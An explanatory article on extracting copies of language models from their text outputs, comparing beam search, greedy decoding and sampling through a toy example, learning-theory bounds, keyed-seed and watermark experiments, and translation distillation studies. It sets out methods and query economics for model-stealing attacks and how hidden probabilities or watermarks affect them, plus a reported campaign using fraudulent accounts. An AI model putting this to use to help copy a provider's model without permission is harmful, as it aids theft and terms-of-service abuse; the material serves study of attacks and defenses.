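# Model extraction from language-model outputs under beam search and under sampling

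## What is copied, and what the decoder does

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. To extract a language model, someone sends it many prompts, stores the text it returns, and trains a second model to produce the same kind of text from the same prompts. The first model is the victim and the second is the copy. Researchers who work on distillation, a closely related technique, call the two models teacher and student.

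A language model computes probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A separate rule, called the decoder, turns those probabilities into the text a user sees. Some decoders always return the same text for a given prompt and others draw tokens at random, so an attacker can get rather different training data from two services running the same model.

### Extraction and its neighbours

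Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, give a formal definition. An attacker has a query budget, meaning a limit on the number of requests they can afford. Within it they choose prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and collect the victim's answers $M(x_1), \dots, M(x_N)$. The copy is the model $M'$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(M'(x_i),\, M(x_i)\big)$$

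where $L$ measures how far apart two answers are. The attacker can fine-tune a smaller existing model or train one from scratch. The prompts can come from public data, as He, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark*, point out, and the payoff is that the attacker stops paying for the service or sells a cheaper version of it. In RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide to the attack, the difficulty is "low-moderate" where the provider has no access controls or query limits, and higher for models with complex outputs.

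The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines model extraction a little differently, as an attempt to learn a model's architecture and parameters through queries. It cites work by Carlini and colleagues that recovered the hidden dimension and one layer of production language models. But the decoder most directly affects attempts to copy a model's behaviour, because the decoded text is the copy's training data.

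Distillation is the same technique as extraction, but done with permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), AI companies routinely distil their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions. In the same announcement, Anthropic accuses three competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting capabilities from its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The alleged extraction counts as an attack because of the fake accounts and the breach of the terms of service. The training procedure can be the same in both cases, so results about distillation also apply to extraction when the student saw only the teacher's text.

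Training-data extraction instead targets the text the victim model learned from, such as an email address it memorised. Zhao and colleagues classify it as model extraction because they regard the training data as the source of the model's behaviour, while NIST lists the two separately. NIST's usage is more helpful here because an attacker can recover a memorised phone number and still be unable to reproduce anything else the model does.

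The attacker sends and receives text, and sees no probabilities unless a particular experiment provides them. This is realistic for most commercial services today. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the victim's distribution as "typically inaccessible" through commercial interfaces. This was less true a few years earlier, when OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 returned probabilities for the top tokens. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for the GPT-5 series (a logprob is the logarithm of a token's probability), although the same user did get some logprobs from GPT-5.1.

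### From probabilities to text

The formula above writes the victim's answer as $M(x)$, a function of the prompt alone, which is accurate for some decoders but not others. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes a text-generation service as two black boxes in a row, a model followed by a decoder. The inner distribution is the next-token probabilities that the model computes, and the final distribution is the probabilities with which outputs reach the user after decoding. The paper defines both for single tokens, but an attacker collects whole answers, so it is easier to think of the final distribution as running over whole outputs.

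A toy model that writes exactly two tokens shows how far the two distributions can differ. For some fixed prompt, its inner distribution for the first token is "the" 0.5, "a" 0.4 and "one" 0.1. The second token depends on the first:

- after "the": "red" 0.4, "blue" 0.35, "green" 0.25
- after "a": "red" 0.9, "blue" 0.1
- after "one": "red" 1.0

Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the probability of each of the six possible outputs. The most probable complete output, called the mode, is "a red", at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

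**Greedy decoding** picks the most likely token at every step. It picks "the" and then "red", a sequence with a probability of only 0.20. It misses a much more likely sequence starting with "a" because it fixes the first token before evaluating the second step.

**Beam search** keeps the most probable partial outputs at each step, up to a fixed number called the beam width, and returns the most probable finished output at the end. With a width of 2, it keeps "the" (0.5) and "a" (0.4) after the first step and drops "one". It then extends both, which gives "the red" 0.20, "the blue" 0.175, "the green" 0.125, "a red" 0.36 and "a blue" 0.04, and it returns "a red". This is the mode, but beam search can miss the mode in other cases because it may drop a partial output that would have led to it. With a width of 1, beam search is the same as greedy decoding. Both methods are deterministic, so repeating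 a prompt always gives the same output.

**Sampling**, or stochastic decoding, draws each token at random according to its probability. Over many runs, plain sampling returns all six outputs, with "a red" in 36% of runs and "a blue" in 4%. In the final distribution, each output's probability is the product of its token probabilities in the inner distribution. Services often reshape the probabilities before drawing, commonly in one of three ways.

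The temperature $T$ divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. This is the same as raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they sum to 1. At $T = 0.5$ each probability is squared before rescaling, so the first-token values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 become about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. A very low temperature doesn't necessarily produce the mode, because temperature acts on one token at a time. As $T$ approaches zero, the toy model's output approaches the greedy answer, "the red".

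Top-k and top-p sampling both truncate the distribution by removing unlikely tokens and rescaling the rest. Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens at every step. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so the size of the set varies. Naseh and colleagues explain that a varying set is preferable because the model's probabilities are flat at some steps and peaked at others, and a single $k$ suits only some of them. With $k = 2$, the toy model loses "one" at the first step and "green" after "the". With $p = 0.8$, it also loses "one", but it keeps all three colours after "the", where the probabilities are fairly flat, and only "red" after "a", where "red" has probability 0.9.

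The same inner distribution therefore yields these final distributions:

| Output | Greedy | Beam search, width 2 | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the red | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.276 | 0.296 | 0.222 |
| the blue | 0 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.211 | 0.259 | 0.194 |
| the green | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0 | 0.139 |
| a red | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.376 | 0.400 | 0.444 |
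| a blue | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.044 | 0 |
| one red | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.024 | 0 | 0 |

Providers can also combine these methods. According to *Text generation strategies*, Hugging Face's decoding guide for its open-source Transformers library, users can turn on sampling within beam search, so a beam setting alone does not guarantee a fixed output.

A service's choice of decoder depends mostly on the task. Naseh and colleagues describe beam search as common in machine translation, where the input limits the good outputs, and sampling as preferred for stories, where people want variety. Hugging Face's library defaults to greedy decoding, but its example configuration for translation uses a beam width of 4, and its guide suggests beam search for summaries and sampling for creative writing.

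The public evidence is patchier for chat and reasoning models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asked gpt-5-nano for a temperature of 0.1 and got an error stating that the model supports only the default value of 1. A contributor to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, on the same forum, found that OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when the user sets its reasoning effort to "none". These are users' reports about one company's GPT-5 series, and other models may well differ. A temperature fixed at 1 suggests that the model uses sampling, and it removes the user's simplest way to make the outputs nearly deterministic. It does not show whether the provider truncates the distribution behind the interface.

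### Three goals

Whether any of this matters to an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts attacks on classifiers by motive. A thief wants a model that does the task without the cost of developing it. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a stand-in for preparing further attacks, so it has to behave like the victim model, including making the same mistakes.

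The thief's goal is task performance, the share of inputs the copy answers correctly. Jagielski and colleagues consider this the easiest goal, because the copy need not reproduce the victim's errors and may even outperform it. The campaigns Anthropic describes seem to have had this goal, since they targeted skills such as coding, tool use and reasoning.

Classifiers have right answers to count. Translations mostly don't, and there researchers rely on BLEU, a score of word overlap with a reference text:

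$$\text{BLEU} = b \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs in the candidate text that also occur in the reference, counting each run at most as many times as it appears in the reference. The factor $b$ is below 1 when the candidate is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise, so a model cannot score well by printing only the few words most likely to be correct. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. For example, He and colleagues report 30.3 on the translation benchmark WMT14 without their watermark (a hidden pattern in word choice) and 30.2 with one version of it.

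BLEU is a crude score. When "a red" is compared with "the red", one of the two words matches but the only word pair does not. The formula multiplies its terms, so that one zero makes the whole score zero, which is a reason to compute BLEU over a full test set rather than sentence by sentence. A good translation that uses different words from the reference also scores badly.

Agreement is how closely the copy's outputs match the victim's on the same inputs. Jagielski and colleagues call this fidelity and measure it on classifiers as the probability that both models give the same top label. For text, the nearest equivalent is the share of inputs on which the two outputs are identical. Long answers rarely match word for word, so a graded score is more practical, and BLEU can also be used here with the victim's output as the reference. A copy's BLEU score can therefore measure task performance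 or agreement, depending on whether the reference comes from a human translator or the victim.

Agreement with the victim and accuracy can conflict. Suppose the right answer in the toy example is "a blue" and the service uses beam search. The victim then always returns "a red", so a copy that agrees with it perfectly is always wrong. The strictest form of agreement is functional equivalence, which means identical behaviour on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that for some networks, achieving this takes a number of queries exponential in the network's width, and they argue that training on a victim's answers is poorly suited to the task.

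The remaining goal is to match the final distribution, i.e. to produce each output as often as the victim does. An attacker might want this in order to find out whether a particular record was in the victim's training data, since such tests work better on a copy whose confidence closely tracks the victim's. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

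where $P$ is the victim's distribution over outputs $y$ and $Q$ is the copy's. It is zero only when the two are identical. Naseh and colleagues use it to check whether their reconstructed decoder behaves like the real one. An attacker who sees only text cannot compute it directly, because $P$ is unknown, but can still measure what probability the copy assigns to texts that the victim produced. Zhao and colleagues recommend a score of this kind, cross-perplexity, for large generative models, whose varied answers make exact matching impractical.

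Under a deterministic decoder, matching the victim's final distribution is equivalent to agreeing with it perfectly, because all the probability is on one output. Under sampling, a copy can match the distribution exactly and still often disagree with the victim. In the toy model with plain sampling, a copy that has learned all six probabilities exactly prints the same two words as the victim in about 23% of runs, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. A cruder copy that always prints "a red" agrees in 36% of runs. The cruder copy is therefore better by agreement, but its divergence from the victim is infinite, compared with zero for the exact copy, because it gives no probability to five outputs that the victim can produce.

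## Why one fixed output per input is easier to learn

There is a fairly simple argument that a victim with a deterministic decoder is easier to copy than one that samples:

1. A deterministic victim is a function, so each prompt has exactly one output.
2. The copy's training data therefore never contains two different answers to the same prompt.
3. A copy can therefore fit the data perfectly and reach a loss of zero.
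4. So the attacker needs fewer queries to get close agreement.

The argument mostly holds for greedy decoding. It is weaker for beam search, because the copy may be unable to represent what the search computes. It fails for some decoders whose outputs are repeatable but follow no rule a learner could find.

### The loss floor

Developers usually train language models with the log loss. For each training example, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gives to the victim's output. In the toy example under beam search, a copy that gives "a red" a probability of 1 has a loss of −log 1 = 0.

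Under plain sampling, no copy can do this well. With $P$ and $Q$ as the victim's and the copy's distributions, as before, the copy's average loss on fresh outputs is

$$-\sum_y P(y)\log Q(y) = H(P) + D(P \,\|\, Q), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$$

Training can reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ to zero, but it cannot reduce the other term, the entropy $H(P)$ of the victim's outputs. For the toy model's six outputs, this entropy is about 1.61 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, it is about 1.41 nats because the most likely outputs have more of the probability.

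A copy that reaches a loss of 1.61 is perfect, but the attacker doesn't know that 1.61 is the lowest possible loss. An average loss of 1.7 could come from a slightly wrong copy of this victim or from a perfect copy of a more random one. With a deterministic victim, the lowest possible loss is zero, so the attacker knows that any loss above zero is error and can try to train it away.

The floor applies to fresh outputs but not necessarily to the training set. If an attacker sends each prompt only once, the training set contains no direct contradictions, even if the victim samples, so a large enough copy can memorise every answer and reach zero training loss. If the toy victim happened to return "one red", that copy would always print "one red", although the victim does so only 10% of the time. Zero training loss is therefore good evidence of agreement only if the victim would give the same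 answers again.

### Ruling out candidates

An attacker needs fewer queries against a deterministic victim because one wrong output is enough to rule out a candidate copy. Suppose the attacker is choosing among a million candidate models, one of which computes exactly the victim's function. A candidate that is wrong on at least 1% of prompts matches the victim on all of $n$ randomly chosen prompts with probability at most $0.99^n$. The chance that any such candidate matches on all $n$ is therefore at most $10^6 \times 0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at about 1,670 prompts.

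When the victim samples, a mismatch between two outputs is weak evidence that two models differ, so the attacker has to compare frequencies. If the only two candidates differ only in whether they start 50% or 51% of their outputs with "the", telling them apart with a 5% chance of error takes about 27,000 outputs. For two deterministic candidates that differ on 1% of prompts, it takes about 300, or just one if the attacker knows a prompt on which they differ.

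Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a general version of this. Their subject is imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from recordings of the expert's behaviour, and they show that ordinary next-token training is a special case. The expert is then the victim, and each recording is a prompt with its output. They measure the gap between copy and victim with the squared Hellinger distance,

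$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2$$

averaged over prompts. In this convention it runs from 0 to 2, though many textbooks put a factor of ½ in front. If a finite class $\Pi$ of candidate models contains the victim, and the attacker picks the candidate with the lowest log loss on $n$ examples, then with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

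This bound holds for both deterministic and stochastic victims and doesn't explicitly depend on output length. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 16.8, so the attacker needs about 3,360 examples to guarantee a distance of 0.01.

But a distance of 0.01 is worth much more against a deterministic victim. If the copy gives the one right output a probability of $q$, the distance for that prompt is $(1-\sqrt{q})^2 + (1-q)$, and the second term is the probability of a wrong output. The copy's rate of wrong outputs is therefore at most 0.01. (The paper's own lemma has a looser constant and gives 0.04.)

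For a victim that samples, the natural measure of error is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of outputs. It can be as large as the square root of the squared Hellinger distance, so a squared distance of 0.01 guarantees a total variation of at most 0.1. To guarantee at most 0.01, the attacker would need a squared distance of 0.0001 and about 336,000 examples, a hundred times as many as for 0.1.

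Comparing two upper bounds doesn't prove that sampling is harder, because a better method might close the gap. Foster and colleagues therefore treat the two cases separately as well, this time in terms of task performance. Suppose a task gives each output a total score between 0 and $R$. For a deterministic victim, the copy's average score falls short of the victim's by at most $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. With the same million candidates and 3,360 examples, this is about 0.04 on a task scored from 0 to 1. For a stochastic victim, the bound on the shortfall is of the order of

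$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

plus a term that shrinks nearly as fast as $1/n$. The paper also proves that the slower rate is unavoidable in the worst case. It constructs a problem with only two candidate victims in which every learning method, with a probability of at least 1/8, falls short by at least a constant times $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

$\sigma^2$ measures how much the victim's random choices change its expected score. It is zero for a deterministic victim and also for one that samples among many wordings of an equally good answer. Randomness may therefore make extraction little or no harder for an attacker who only wants to match the victim's skill. It makes extraction harder mainly when the attacker wants the victim's exact probabilities, or when one unlucky token can make the answer wrong.

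An attacker can't use these figures to estimate how many queries are needed, because a million candidates is a tiny class. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, for which the same formula gives about two trillion examples. Anthropic's accusation against its three competitors involved only 16 million exchanges. The theory is useful for understanding how the error shrinks as the data grows, and how a rate of $1/n$ differs from $1/\sqrt{n}$.

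### Outputs that are not quite fixed

In practice, a temperature of zero doesn't always make a victim model give the same output for the same prompt. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists distillation among the procedures that wrongly assume it does. The cause is rounding. A computer's sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order in which it adds them, and fast GPU code chooses that order based on the size and shape of the batch, the group of requests it processes together. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last bit can change which one scores higher. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, points out that the calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch. The user still sees variation because the same request lands in a different batch each time.

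*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small experiment that ran one prompt through the model Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged from the original at token 58, while the other three batches reproduced the original exactly. With only one prompt, the experiment shows that batching can change greedy output, but not how often it does.

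This weakens the argument only slightly. If 1% of prompts each had two equally likely outputs, the loss floor would rise from zero to about 0.007 nats. These demonstrations concern greedy decoding, but beam search also ranks options by score, so near-ties presumably affect it too.

Apart from such flips, an attacker gains nothing by sending a deterministic victim the same prompt twice. The attacker can therefore use the whole query budget on new prompts, which helps the copy agree with the victim. But the attacker cannot use repetition to find out how close the other outputs came to being returned. The toy victim would return "a red" every time, whether that output had a probability of 0.36 or 0.99.

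### Whether a copy can represent beam search

The guarantee from Foster and colleagues requires a class of candidates that contains the victim. An attacker who uses the victim's own architecture may not meet this condition, depending on the decoder, because the copy has to reproduce the final distribution (after decoding) and the architecture was built to produce the inner one (before decoding).

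The condition holds exactly for plain sampling, because the two distributions are the same and so the victim's own weights are a perfect solution. It very nearly holds for greedy decoding, because a network can multiply its raw scores by a large constant in its last layer, which has the same effect as a very low temperature.

No such rescaling works for beam search. In the toy model, the victim's inner distribution favours "the" as the first token, but its beam-search output starts with "a". Sharpening the inner distribution only raises the probability the copy gives to "the red", which is the wrong output. Without sharpening, the victim's own weights give "a red" a probability of 0.36, a loss of 1.02 nats on data where zero is supposedly achievable. To reach zero, a copy that writes one token at a time has to give "a" a probability of 1 at the first step, although the reason for choosing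 "a" only appears at the second. The victim finds that reason by trying both continuations, whereas the copy has to work it out in a single pass through the network, before it has written either.

A big enough network can certainly do this for two tokens. Whether a network of the victim's size can do it for long outputs and wide beams is an empirical question. The attacker can also run beam search on the copy, and then the copy only has to rank outputs in the right order. The victim's weights would again be a perfect solution, but they don't minimize the log loss used in training, which keeps falling as the probability of "a red" approaches 1.

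Foster and colleagues have a version of their bound for a class that doesn't contain the victim, which adds an extra term. For a deterministic victim, this term is twice the logarithm of the average of $1/q$, where $q$ is the probability that the best available candidate gives to the victim's output. If $q$ is always 0.99, the term adds about 0.02 to the bound on the squared distance. If $q$ is always 0.36, the term is about 2.04, and the bound is uninformative because the squared distance can never exceed 2.

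The error bound can also grow with the length of the output. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) analyses a polynomial-time algorithm whose error bound includes a term proportional to the output length times the squared distance of the best candidate from the target model. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) gives a method for which the number of examples needed grows only linearly with the length, but the method compares every pair of candidates. This takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million candidates and is infeasible for deep networks.

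A more complex function can slow down copying even when the two models have the same architecture. Foster and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to close open brackets in the right order, then trained a fresh model of the same design on its outputs. With the number of examples held fixed, the copy did worse as the sequences got longer. They attribute this to the function becoming more complex, and they found that the original model's weights also grew with sequence length. If beam search makes the victim's function more complex than greedy decoding does, a copy trained on the same number of examples would probably do worse too.

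### Repeatable outputs with no simple rule

A provider could sample but compute the random seed from the prompt with a secret key. The same prompt would then always give the same seed and hence the same output. The victim would be a function from prompts to outputs, so by the argument above it should be easy to copy.

Sampling with a seed computed from a keyed hash of the prompt also gives one fixed output per input, but this doesn't make outputs on new prompts easier to learn. A good keyed hash gives even slightly different prompts seeds that look unrelated. The copy can memorise the outputs it has seen, but it cannot predict which of the likely outputs the seed will select on a new prompt. Its best prediction is the ordinary sampling distribution, so for prompts like the toy one, the loss floor on new prompts is still 1.61 nats. An attacker who wants those probabilities can still get fresh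 draws by slightly rewording a prompt.

The bound from Foster and colleagues covers the number of examples but not computing time, and it is surprisingly favourable here. Suppose the attacker already knows the model's probabilities and lacks only a 128-bit key. There are then $2^{128}$ candidates, one for each key, and by this bound the attacker needs only about 18,300 examples to reach a distance of 0.01. So the data contains enough information to identify the key. But with a secure hash, the attacker has no practical way to find it other than trying the keys one by one, and $2^{128}$ is far too many to try.

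Without the key, the attacker can only build a lookup table of prompts and outputs. For a deterministic expert with no structure shared between situations, Foster and colleagues' bound on the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of distinct situations, which for a language model means the number of distinct prompts. The argument that deterministic victims are easier to learn therefore also requires that the copy's training procedure can find the rule that links prompts to outputs.

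Watermarked decoding can be used to test this condition, because some watermarks are samplers with a secret key and adjustable difficulty. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained copies on text from several such watermarks. One of these, Scott Aaronson's scheme, hashes the last $k$ tokens with the key to give every token $i$ a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the highest $r_i^{1/p_i}$, where $p_i$ is the model's probability for that token.

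Suppose the scores for "the", "a" and "one" at the first step of the toy model are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7. The three values are then about 0.25, 0.57 and 0.03, and the decoder picks "a". Over many random scores, the decoder picks each token as often as its probability implies, so the text resembles ordinary sampling. But the probabilities and the last $k$ tokens together determine each choice. With a short window, the same scores recur often, which creates a pattern that a copy can learn. A long window behaves more like the seed computed from the whole prompt.

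Gu and colleagues generated 640,000 outputs of 256 tokens from Llama 2 7B with this decoder and fine-tuned a second Llama 2 7B on them. They then sampled from the fine-tuned model without the key or the special decoder, and tested whether its text carried the watermark. The test gives a p-value, the chance that text written without the key would match the key at least as well. Text with no watermark has a median p-value of 0.5.

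| Window $k$ | Median p-value, victim | Median p-value, copy | Repeated three-token runs in the victim's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^{-75}$ | $3 \times 10^{-17}$ | 34% |
| 3 | $5 \times 10^{-73}$ | 0.006 | 14% |
| 4 | $4 \times 10^{-72}$ | 0.3 | 9% |

With a window of two tokens, the copy clearly learned part of the rule, but with four it learned almost nothing. Even at two, the copy's text matches the key much less closely than the victim's text does, so the copy favours the victim's choices but doesn't make them reliably. The short window also has a drawback for the provider, because it makes the victim's text very repetitive, whereas the unwatermarked model repeats only 3% of its three-token runs.

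The larger number of possible token combinations in a longer window cannot be the whole explanation, because the implementation adds the $k$ token numbers together before hashing. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so there are at most about 64,000 different sums for a window of two and 128,000 for a window of four. The training data had 164 million tokens, over a thousand for each possible sum. A model that learned to add the token numbers could have built a decent table of the scores. The copy seems instead to have memorised which tokens follow common short runs, though the experiment doesn't test this directly. More data did help with the two-token window, where the p-value kept falling as the training data grew from 5 million to 164 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

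Later studies are consistent with this. *Watermark Basins* (2026) trained students of 24 different architectures on a victim that used *TextSeal* (2026), a sampler that draws each token under one of two secret keys. It tested windows of one, two and three tokens, and the watermark was hardest to detect in the students' text when the window was three tokens. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) used a different kind of watermark, which favours a secret set of tokens in certain contexts. After training on 40,000 outputs, its students produced text that the detector flagged 79% of the time for one victim and 81% for another, compared with about 1.4% for students of unwatermarked victims.

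Gu and colleagues also tested a scheme whose scores depend only on a token's position in the output. When every output used the same list of scores, the copy learned the watermark almost completely, with a test statistic of −561 compared with the victim's −593 (lower values mean a stronger watermark). When each output started at one of 256 random points in the list, so that a single prompt could have many outputs, the copy's statistic was weaker, at −453.

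In another experiment, they watermarked half of the training outputs with one key and half with a second, so that the same context could have two different right answers. For Aaronson's scheme with a two-token window, the copy's median p-value rose from $3 \times 10^{-17}$ to 0.003 for one key and 0.004 for the other. This is about the most direct test there is of whether contradictory outputs make a victim harder to copy. However, each key had half as much training text, which probably accounts for some of the change.

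## What beam-search outputs show and hide

Most of the evidence on learning from beam-search outputs comes from machine translation, where researchers wanted smaller models for their own use. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced the method that much of this work still follows. Kim and Rush trained a large teacher, ran beam search with it on the source sentences of the training set, and trained a small student on the results with the ordinary log loss. An attacker trains a student the same way on the outputs of a victim that uses beam search, as some have done with commercial translation services.

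### Replacing a distribution with one output

Kim and Rush start from the goal of matching the teacher's whole distribution over outputs. For one prompt $x$, the ideal loss is the average log loss from the previous section, with $P$ now standing for the victim's inner distribution over complete outputs:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid x) \log Q(y \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ outputs of 20 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum.

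The first approximation replaces $P$ with a distribution that has all its probability on the mode. Finding the mode is also intractable, so the second approximation uses the beam-search output $\hat{y}$ in its place. Only one term of the sum is left:

$$L(x) \approx -\log Q(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

In the toy model, this keeps "a red" and discards the other five outputs, which together have 64% of the probability.

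Kim and Rush found that the teacher's greedy output had, on average, only 1.3% of the probability in English–German translation and 2.3% in Thai–English. The five best beam outputs together had 2.8% and 3.8%. These figures don't strongly support their argument that beam search's success in translation suggests a single output holds a large part of the probability. They admit that the mode looks like a poor approximation and mention that sampling from the teacher would give an unbiased estimate of the ideal loss, but they found that the approximate mode worked well in practice.

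### A narrow copy

The English–German teacher was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time. It had four layers of 1,000 units, 221 million parameters and a beam width of 5. The student had two layers of 500 units and 84 million parameters.

| Model | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam search | Perplexity | Probability of its own greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 1.3% |
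| Student trained on human translations | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 0.9% |
| Student trained on beam outputs | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 | 16.9% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, measured here on human translations. A lower value means that the model gives those translations a higher probability.

The student gives its own greedy output 13 times as much probability as the teacher does, and it gives human translations much less. If it had learned the teacher's distribution, its perplexity would be near 6.7 and its greedy output would have a probability of around 1.3%. The student translates nearly as well as the teacher, but it has learned a sharp peak around the teacher's beam outputs and little about the rest of the distribution. Kim and Rush think the method works because a small network doesn't have to use parameters on translations that the teacher would rarely return.

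A perfect copy of a deterministic victim would give the victim's output a probability of 100%, far above 16.9%. The gap per token is smaller, since a 25-token output with a probability of 16.9% averages about 93% per token.

The two BLEU columns help answer the previous section's question of whether a copy can learn to produce in a single pass what beam search finds by trying alternatives. The teacher gains 1.8 points from beam search, while the student gains only 0.1. With greedy decoding, the student beats the teacher by 1.2 points. So a network less than half the teacher's size learned most of the benefit of a five-wide search. These scores compare outputs with human references, though, so they measure task performance, not the student's agreement with the teacher.

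Kim and Rush also trained a student on the teacher's token probabilities together with the human translations. Its BLEU was 15.4 with greedy decoding and 17.7 with beam search, well below the student trained only on beam outputs. But its perplexity was 8.0 and its greedy output had a probability of 1.0%, both much closer to the teacher's values than the other student's were. A provider who hides the probabilities therefore makes the distribution harder to match, but this experiment gives no reason to think that hiding them protects the victim's skill.

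### Why beam outputs are simpler than human text

Human translators render the same phrase in different ways, and a student trained on their work has to learn that variation. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019) measured how much of it a teacher removes. Their students were non-autoregressive models, which are very sensitive to inconsistent data because they predict all the tokens of an output at once instead of one after another. If half of the training outputs for similar prompts are "the blue" and half are "a red", such a model will print "the red" and "a blue" as often as the two original phrases, because it chooses each word independently.

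One experiment paired English sentences with human translations into German, Spanish and French, without marking which language the model should produce. It measured the data's complexity as the average entropy of a translated word given its corresponding source word. The mixture of all three languages had a complexity of 3.67. Keeping one randomly chosen language for each sentence lowered this to 3.30. Replacing the human translations with the outputs of an ordinary translation model trained on the full mixture lowered it to 2.64, below the 2.81 for the human translations into Spanish alone.

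The random choice also left exactly one output per prompt, but the result was much more complex than the model's outputs. So the teacher's consistency across prompts also matters, for the same reason that it is hard to learn from a victim that uses a secret seed for each prompt.

On ordinary English–German data, the teacher's outputs also followed the word order of the source more closely than human translations did. Zhou and colleagues then compared four decoders, with the same teacher and the same type of student each time:

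| Teacher's decoder | Complexity of the data | Student's BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 3.62 | 6.6 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 10 | 2.41 | 14.6 |
| Greedy | 1.96 | 18.9 |
| Beam search | 1.90 | 19.5 |

The same type of student scored 11.4 when trained on human translations, so beam outputs were much better training data than human text, and plain samples were much worse.

Most attackers would train an ordinary model that writes one token at a time, and beam search probably has less of an advantage there. Such a model can learn that "a" goes with "red", so it doesn't mix two answers in the same way. Zhou and colleagues found that even among non-autoregressive students, the stronger ones did best on more complex data from larger teachers. Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, found a similar pattern in ordinary translation models when they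 weighed quality against carbon footprint. Training on the teacher's token probabilities was generally better for students with 65 million parameters, while training on whole outputs became more competitive at 16 million. An attacker whose copy is as large as the victim may therefore gain little from simpler data.

Simple data can also be wrong. In *Selective Knowledge Distillation for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, Liu, Bao and colleagues (2023) point out that students pick up the teacher's errors, and they select training outputs for quality as well as ease of learning. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) found that students also pick up text the teacher had memorised. The students never saw the original data directly, yet they reproduced 3.4% more training translations exactly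 than models of the same size trained on that data. They also hallucinated more.

*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result, that distilled students memorise less than models trained in the ordinary way. A difference in method may explain the conflict. The 2026 experiments vary a distillation temperature, which applies when a student learns from the teacher's probabilities, whereas Dankers and Raunak's students learned from whole outputs. A memorised sentence typically has a high probability, so beam search is likely to return it intact.

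### The beam output is not the mode

The derivation above treats beam search as a way of finding the mode. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) tested this with a search guaranteed to find the mode. Adding a token to an output always lowers its probability, so the search can drop any partial output already less likely than the best finished one. In practice, this rules out enough outputs for the search to finish.

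In a test of a standard English–German model on 2,169 English sentences, beam search with a width of 10 missed the mode, the model's most probable output, for 57.7% of the sentences. A width of 100 still missed it for 53.6%. But the modes were very poor translations. Exact search, which always finds the mode, scored 2.1 BLEU, compared with 30.3 for beam search. For 51.8% of the sentences, the mode was the empty output, in which the model stops before writing anything.

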